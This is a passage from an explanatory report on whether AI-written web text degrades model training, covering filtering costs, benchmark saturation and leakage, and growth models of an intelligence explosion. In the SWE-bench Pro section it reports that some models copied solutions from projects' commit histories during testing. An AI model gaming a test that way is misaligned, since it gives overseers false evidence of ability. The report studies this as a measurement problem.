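Filtering is far cheaper. Training a model with 750 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens costs about $170 million, using mid-range values for the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, and the extra 32% costs $54 million. A detector with 1 billion parameters could process about 20 trillion tokens for roughly $100,000. It is 750 times smaller than the model, and processing a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on one takes six. Screening ten times as much raw text would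 cost about $1 million.

The detector would miss some AI text, but at the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured on English pages, it would cut the AI share from 24% to about 8%. The token requirement would fall from 1.32-fold to 1.09-fold, and the extra training cost from $54 million to about $16 million. The developer would also lose some human text, which matters little until good text runs short.

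Distortion could be much more expensive to offset. The 2.8-fold token requirement in the earlier distortion example corresponds to nearly eight months of growth in compute, and a larger rise in the loss floor could be impossible to offset however much developers spend. The cost of contamination therefore depends mainly on how much AI text distorts what models learn. Researchers have not yet measured this in experiments at the scale of the leading models.

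### Rising spending and falling prices

Each model generation has generally cost more to train, but any given level of performance has become much cheaper to buy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models on those benchmarks rose. Epoch AI estimates that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

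These are prices for running a finished model, and they can fall because of competition, better chips or smaller models. The cost of training a model of fixed ability has fallen too. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3. *AI in 2030* adds that chip performance per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. Combining the central estimates implies that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 3.3-fold a year.

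Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model. A year later it could train an equally good one for about $31 million, but it spends $250 million on a better one. Its spending has risen 2.5-fold even though the cost of matching the first model has fallen by more than two-thirds.

Rising spending isn't evidence of falling returns, because how much a company spends depends on how much improvement it wants as well as on what that improvement costs. *AI in 2030* estimates that the revenue of the largest AI developers has been growing two- to threefold a year, about as fast as training costs, which gives them a reason to spend more even if each dollar buys as much improvement as before. They would also spend more if returns were falling and they were trying to keep up with competitors. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the cost of the same improvement at different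 dates.

Falling prices make it unlikely that contamination has raised costs by a large factor, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. A 1.32-fold increase in the tokens required, spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, would reduce the annual gain from better algorithms from 2.5-fold to about 2.3-fold. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress, with an interval from 1.3 to 6.3, are much too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

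## Benchmark records and what saturation shows

If the four-link argument is right about how much AI text has slowed progress, benchmark scores should stop rising. But scores can flatten for several reasons, all of which people call "saturation". The best models may have reached the maximum score. They may be stuck well below it, with newer models failing the same questions as older ones. Or the scores may be misleading, because models saw the answers in training or because faulty questions cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Only scores stuck below the maximum, on sound questions whose answers weren't in the training data, would point to a plateau in ability.

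Scores flatten near the maximum even when ability rises steadily. A common statistical model of tests is

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply scores respond to ability. A gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 62% would raise a score of 97% only to about 98%, and a score of 3% only to about 5%. A hard new benchmark therefore tends to look flat at first, then rise steeply, then look flat again, without any change in the pace of progress.

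### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public samples, and Epoch AI scored models on the other 48.

| Model | Release | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
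| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83.0% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the first score as the best in July 2025. The next two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI released the last two, which The Next Web (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the final score to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

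The test changed partway through this record. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it corrected 12 problems and removed 7 more, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If models could never get credit for those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers came from about 30 sound problems, which would make its score about 60% instead of 38%. In that case, about half of the rise between March and July 2026 came from repairing the test. The same adjustment raises o4-mini's score only from 6% to about 10%, so the repairs can't explain most of the rise since 2025.

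Leakage is a reasonable concern because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch AI had withheld, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems, but Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

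Results on FrontierMath show that a limit for one generation of models is weak evidence of a plateau across generations. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI estimated that the models then available could solve less than 70% of the benchmark. Across 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no model had solved in Epoch AI's other runs. Repeated attempts by the same model had almost stopped producing new solutions, but later models solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4 problems.

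When a new test replaces a saturated one, scores can start near zero again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Its training data could not have included a correct answer unless someone had solved one of the problems without the researchers knowing. The low score leaves later models plenty of room to improve, but one round of results can't show whether progress has stalled.

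### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs problems to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a model has to infer the rule behind a puzzle made of coloured grids. The best models scored below 10% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

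ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer. It lets a model carry forward notes it selects, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. A provider harness instead uses the developer's own memory features.

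| Model | Release | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), and the Claude figures come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi). The benchmark is saturated with a provider harness, but with the standard harness the best model still misses about a fifth of the available score. GPT-6.2 Astra also cost about six times as much to run with the standard harness ($24,200 compared with $4,100). A chart that switched from one harness to the other would show a jump unrelated to the model's training data.

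Of these tests, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, comes closest to having scores stuck below the maximum. When the exam was released in January 2025, no model scored above 10%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 53% in June 2026, more than 7 points ahead of the next model, even though it refused some questions. An accurate model may still score well below 100%, because some of the exam's own answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of its answers in chemistry and biology.

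By November 2026, Artificial Analysis was ranking models on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Scores on HLE-Diamond and the original exam can't be combined into a single trend. In June 2026, models still had room to improve on the original exam, and their scores were still rising.

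### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because individual benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025. It combines at least four scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using models tested on several benchmarks. A model that does well on a hard benchmark can therefore get a higher index score than models it ties with on an easy one.

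Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The website Globaia explains that Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so earlier scores can shift by a few points. A plateau would appear as fewer points gained each year.

Growth in the best score on the index shows no sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Using data to September 2026, it put growth since September 2024 at a steady 14 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model a score of 166. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and thezvi reports that it scored 173.4. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by about 23 points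 in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That rate may slightly overstate the trend because the period ends with a record-setting model.

The index is too imprecise to detect a modest effect of AI text. The earlier estimate was that a developer could offset worthless text making up 24% of a training set with about two months' growth in computation. If ability had also fallen two months behind, the index score would be about 2 points lower at the recent pace. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is 6.5 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. The record is therefore evidence against severe damage from AI text, but it can't rule out the slower damage that the four-link argument describes.

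### Leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how leakage and faulty tasks can make a benchmark hard to interpret. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers widely used it to measure models' progress in programming. It contains 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model changes the project's code, and software tests check whether the change is correct.

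In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI found signs that leading models saw some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests reject every correct solution except the original one, a model that solves all the other tasks without having seen the answers would score about 84%. Scores that level off around there would be weak evidence of the models' ability.

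OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its next audit found similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict and some instructions were vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. This leakage happens during the test, so cleaning the training data wouldn't prevent it.

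Leakage and broken tests together can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks accept only the original solution. A model that solves every sound task but has memorised nothing scores 70%. A weaker model that solves only 60% of the sound tasks but has memorised the original solutions to all the broken ones scores 42% + 30% = 72%.

Leakage was already common before most of these benchmarks existed. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, compiled 566 reports covering 91 benchmark datasets. Researchers had found questions from tests such as MMLU in Common Crawl, and parts of 16 test sets in GPT-4's training data. But the compilers counted any overlap above 0% as contamination, so the totals don't show how much leakage raised scores.

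### Reworded test questions

Developers usually look for leaked benchmark questions by searching the training text for exact matches. According to Sainz and colleagues, common methods look for 13 consecutive words, 50 consecutive characters or the complete question. These methods find copied questions but can miss reworded ones.

For example, a test might contain the question "A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?" A chatbot asked for practice questions might write "If each carton holds a dozen pencils, what is the total for seven cartons?" The two share no long run of words or characters, but a model that has memorised the answer to one may give the same answer to the other. Chatbots can produce many such versions, and people may post them on study websites without knowing the originals came from a benchmark.

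In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. Its scores on those tests rose to about GPT-4's level, and checks for matching strings missed the rewordings. They then built a detector that finds the training texts most similar to each test question and has a language model judge whether any of them is a rewording. In two public training sets, they found exact or reworded versions of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They also found some in training data written by GPT models.

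The 13-billion-parameter model was trained directly on the test material, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be, but not how large it is for models trained on ordinary web text. Still, AI text could raise benchmark scores while making the training set worse in other respects. This is another possible reason models trained on recent web crawls did well in Hugging Face's comparison. Withholding test questions gives some protection, and Epoch AI does this with 20 of the original Tier 4 problems.

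### The late-2024 reports about pretraining

Even scores on sound, unleaked benchmarks don't show how much a model learned from web text, because post-training can also raise those scores. This mattered in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The reports attributed these results partly to a shortage of good new text. An OpenAI employee also told The Information that Orion might be coming to resemble older models because it was trained on text they had generated. OpenAI had produced that text deliberately, so this concern was separate from the problem of AI text collected from the web.

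In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS research conference that developers had reached "peak data". He compared web text to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end. His concern was the limited supply of text, not damage from AI-generated text. He suggested synthetic data, AI agents and more computation when a model answers as possible ways forward.

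OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, the highest score for a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, but lower than the 142.7 scored by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more improvement from additional post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. A model can therefore score about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 without a larger pretraining run, and perhaps without learning more from web text.

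However, the index isn't clear evidence that pretraining had slowed. Among models without extended reasoning, the best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months. Progress in this group therefore sped up while journalists were reporting a slowdown, although the early scores are uncertain by several points.

Google's results also weakened the case that pretraining was nearly exhausted. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and its researchers attributed the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. Fortune (2025) reported that this surprised some people in the field who thought developers had little left to gain from pretraining. OpenAI also lists pretraining among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's improvement. Neither company has said how much of the gain came from better text and how much from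 larger models or better training methods.

### How reinforcement learning could hide weaker pretraining

Epoch AI notes that the index began to rise faster around the time developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning models. It also notes that the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score for models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall record since September 2024. If the gains from web text had begun to shrink, these newer methods could have more than made up for it.

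DeepSeek's models show how much post-training can raise scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by further training the same pretrained model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. The updated V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025 also uses that pretrained model and is not a reasoning model, yet it scored 137.1. Even the slower growth of 6 points a year therefore includes improvements from post-training, so it can't be used to measure what models learn from web text.

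Reinforcement learning may also raise scores mainly in subjects where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics. Lee finds that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks and 166 overall. An average across benchmarks could keep rising while a model's knowledge of obscure history or rare diseases did not improve. But reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because a model has to produce some correct attempts before training can make them more common. Very poor pretraining would eventually limit reasoning scores as well.

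### Measurements that would separate the two

Researchers could look for weaker pretraining by measuring the loss of base models, which have finished pretraining but not started post-training. The test text would have to be human-written and absent from every model's training set. New web pages are unsuitable because AI may have written them. Researchers could instead use newly transcribed conversations, undigitised letters from archives, or articles written under supervision. To compare models from different developers, they would also need to report loss in bits per byte.

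Comparing one generation's loss with a scaling-law forecast would probably be too crude to detect the effect of AI text. Roberts and colleagues' forecast for their largest model was off by about 1%, several times the rise in loss expected if 24% of a training set were worthless text. A clearer test would be to train two otherwise identical base models, one on web text from before 2022 and one on recent text, and test both on the same fresh human writing. The developer could match the two collections by topic and kind of website to separate the effect of AI text from changes in subject matter.

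Average loss can miss the disappearance of rare facts, so researchers would also need to test recall. The closest existing test is AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and how often models invent answers. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on it in June 2026, 7 points above the previous leader, mainly because it gave more correct answers. This is mild evidence against a widespread loss of knowledge. But Artificial Analysis also finds that larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to recall more facts, and suggests that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. A larger model could recall more facts even if its training text had become worse.

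Testing recall in two base models of the same size, one trained on older text and one on recent text, would avoid this problem. If AI text crowds out rare content, the model trained on recent text should recall fewer facts that appear in only a few human-written documents from before 2022, even if both models recall common facts equally well.

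## Growth models of a plateau and of an intelligence explosion

Benchmark records cover only past progress, so researchers use growth models to study whether AI will level off or speed up. Economists developed these models to explain how research raises productivity. In these models, progress slows as improvements get harder to find and speeds up as better AI systems do more of the searching.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take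 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the total time never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are.

In both cases, each doubling takes more papers than the last. An intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with research that takes more and more work, and the third link of the four-link argument (each generation takes more work) doesn't imply the fourth (progress flattens) without further assumptions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress in research generally can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, as long as the capacity to do the work grows faster than the amount required.

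### The growth equation

The standard model expresses this as

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the quality of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

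While people do the research, R grows only as fast as developers hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of S multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − λ). With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month, the times are as follows:

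| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2nd | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 5th | 0.57 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 10th | 0.29 | 1 | 6.5 |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last at r = 1.2, and about 23% more at r = 0.7. These percentages also depend on λ, but r alone determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 instead of fixing β, which makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last at r = 0.7.

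### Slowing growth and a ceiling

When r is below 1, S still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the last column of the table, S doubles 6.4 times in the first year, 2.6 times in the second and 1.7 times in the third, growing roughly as the 3.3rd power of time. Eth and Davidson call this outcome a "fizzle", but in their version software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current annual pace from software and hardware together.

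At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the equation add up to less than eight months, so S becomes infinite within that time. Some limit has to stop the process before then.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds a ceiling as a separate assumption. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after AI takes over the research, which is 20 to 53 doublings. They then subtract a constant from r at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, or between 3 and 9. Growth then slows, even though most of the possible improvement is still to come. They acknowledge that they chose this particular decline in r without much evidence.

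A ceiling can also come from the link between software and what the resulting AI can do. Better algorithms help less and less if the model's loss is approaching a floor, such as the one that consistently wrong training examples create in theory. Or progress may need an input that nothing else can replace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which

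capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. The four-link argument needs human text to play the part that computation plays here.

### Explosion forecasts

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often the cumulative research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI:

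| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant, and its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes the threshold. They raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency measurements leave out new capabilities and gains from post-training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing, and an explosion driven only by software would lack that growth. Both adjustments are judgements, and they are about as large as the effect in question. Eth and Davidson reluctantly put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI fully automates the research, that hardware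 stays constant and that society doesn't intervene.

Davidson and Houlden turned this into a simulation. It begins when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that research immediately speeds up by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, rather than by 900 times, because experiments still need chips. For r, they use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In about 60% of the simulations, AI progresses at least as much in one year as it would in three years at the recent pace from software and hardware combined. In about 20%, it makes at least ten years' worth of progress in one year. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

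The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In research for its scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI help, then adjusted for AI doing the work. Their median forecast is that AI will take eight months to go from superhuman programming to superhuman AI research. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. Davidson and Houlden also cite the more skeptical Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten.

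Training time could delay an explosion, because each new system now takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, any number of runs fits into 20 months. They treat this as an open question, because gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the models.

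*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other research sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

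### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The Forethought models start from full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Two of them, who work at METR, write in a METR note (2026) that they want to know whether forecasts of AI capability should allow for acceleration.

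Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research, r in the earlier equation, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the last factor they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Gaining one point then takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which requires roughly 15% more research effort when the return is 1. The loop sustains itself if each point of capability supplies that much extra effort.

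One estimate of how close developers are to an intelligence explosion compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that a related model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, so the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it would need.

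This result could move in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high. If the real gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. But they also list an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency across all AI development rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no change in research inputs, the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing. The calculation is a reasonable argument against an explosion already being under way, but it is much weaker as a forecast for 2027 or 2028.

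Progress won't necessarily flatten soon if the loop falls short of the threshold. AI has advanced quickly with a weak loop because companies kept adding people and chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that growth could end with shortages of electricity or capital, or with local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

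### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report these figures:

| Measure | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' own estimate of their productivity gain | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Choices about how to proceed with research, compared with human researchers' choices | Anthropic | AI better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |
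| Share of research computing spent on running coding models | OpenAI | Grew 100-fold in six months |
| Technical workers' own estimate of their productivity gain | METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

All five point upwards, but none directly measures how much faster AI improves. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. A share of computing that rose 100-fold in six months must have started at 1% or less. A chart from OpenAI, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, calls for the same caution. It shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's researchers clearly find the tools worth using, but the chart doesn't measure what they get for the money.

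People also judge their own speed-up poorly, and their employers have a commercial interest in a high estimate. METR's 2025 study of experienced programmers, which Cunningham and colleagues call influential, measured productivity and found that AI tools reduced it. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the study is more useful as a warning about self-reports than as evidence of the tools' current effect.

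In a July 2026 METR experiment, AI agents worked on their own to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who strip the low branches and can't reach the rest. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where their gains levelled off is unreliable.

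Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. But in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

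### Adding human data to the model

None of the equations so far contains a separate term for data. In the Forethought models, data is one part of "software", so AI researchers can improve it as they improve algorithms, and it never runs short. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute keeps raising capability by as much as it has recently. The contamination argument implies that this assumption is false, so their forecast can't be used as evidence against the argument.

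When data is a separate input in a growth model, the outcome depends on how easily something else can replace it. Suppose software S and human data D both start at 1, data has a weight of 10%, and S then improves 1,000-fold while D stays the same.

| How the two inputs combine | Formula for capability | Capability at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software fully replaces data | 0.9S + 0.1D | 900 |
| Software partly replaces data | S^0.9 × D^0.1 | 501 |
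| Software replaces data poorly | 1/(0.9/S + 0.1/D) | 9.9 |
| Software can't replace data at all | min(S, D) | 1 |

In the third row, capability can never exceed 10, so even an input with a small weight can stop progress if substitution is hard. In the last row, capability grows only as fast as the supply of human data. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the stock of web text grows by at most 10% a year, and at that rate doubling takes seven years.

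The second row leads to a simple condition. If data has weight δ and its supply is constant, AI research effort grows as S^(1 − δ) instead of S, and progress accelerates only if

r × (1 − δ) > 1

At Davidson and Houlden's median of r = 1.2, a data weight above one-sixth turns an explosion into slowing growth. At r = 3, the weight would have to be above two-thirds. Even with slowing growth, software would keep improving without a ceiling. With a weight of 30%, r = 1.2, β = 1 and human data growing by 10% a year, software growth would settle at a little over 20% a year. Software now grows about threefold a year, so most people would probably call that a plateau.

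Nobody has measured which row of the table is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each unit of data, so data needn't become a bottleneck. They also cite a post by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and post-training examples. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, whereas developers can keep producing post-training data and may be able to automate much of that work.

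Which row best fits the training experiments depends on the subject. Computation replaces human data fairly well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and less well where developers can only rewrite human documents. For knowledge that no one can check easily, the third row may fit better.

Growth models based on data don't necessarily predict a plateau. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data makes automated tasks more productive and lets AI take over new ones. Automation is always slow in the long run, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law in time. Growth still becomes explosive once the economy also accumulates capital, while wages stagnate.

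### Where contamination enters

Explosion models and contamination arguments both describe AI output returning as an input. In explosion models the output is research that improves the next system, whereas in contamination arguments it is text that makes the training data worse. The model by Cunningham and colleagues includes a beneficial loop through data, in which more capable AI raises economic output, which generates more data, which makes AI more capable. It has no term for AI output that lowers the quality of the data.

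Such a term is easy to add to the condition above. Suppose that the amount of useful data changes as S^κ when software improves. Contamination makes κ negative, and verified AI output makes it positive. Progress then accelerates if

r × (1 − δ + δκ) > 1

The earlier, deliberately pessimistic estimate of dilution put the share of training text that teaches a model nothing at 24% by August 2026. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since ChatGPT's release, S has doubled about six times. Losing 24% of useful data over six doublings corresponds to a κ of about −0.07. With r = 1.2 and a data weight of 10%, the left side falls only from 1.080 to 1.072. Contamination would bring it below 1 only if it destroyed more than a third of the useful data every time software doubled.

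Dilution could still decide the outcome if the left side were already very close to 1, but in that case almost any other factor could too. The calculation also leaves out distortion, because no value of κ can represent a loss floor.

If verified output makes useful data grow as fast as the software, κ is 1 and the condition returns to r > 1, the same as if human data were not scarce. A verifier can therefore remove the data constraint as well as protect a training set from bad text, but only in subjects where it works.

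That limitation suggests a mixed outcome. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A developer can easily test whether a change makes training faster, so AI could improve rapidly at AI research. It might improve only slowly at work that is harder to check, because data is lacking. A forecaster who looked only at coding benchmarks would then report an explosion, even if progress in medical judgement had reached a plateau.

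### Sceptics of a self-contained explosion

Some sceptics accept that AI will automate AI research but dispute the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive shortly afterwards. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that nobody can become good at problem-solving without a supply of problems, which only slow contact with the real world provides. On this view, a data centre full of AI researchers would run out of useful problems. AI companies would have to put their systems to work in hospitals, factories and offices and learn from the failures, which takes time however fast the systems think.

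In the model's terms, Reed treats real-world experience as a data input that software can't replace. This is a stronger objection to an explosion than web contamination, because it would hold even if every page on the web were human-written. Reed's claim that this input can come only from outside is the weak point, because simulated workplaces and automatically checked problems already supply some of it. How well skills learned that way carry over to real work is an empirical question.

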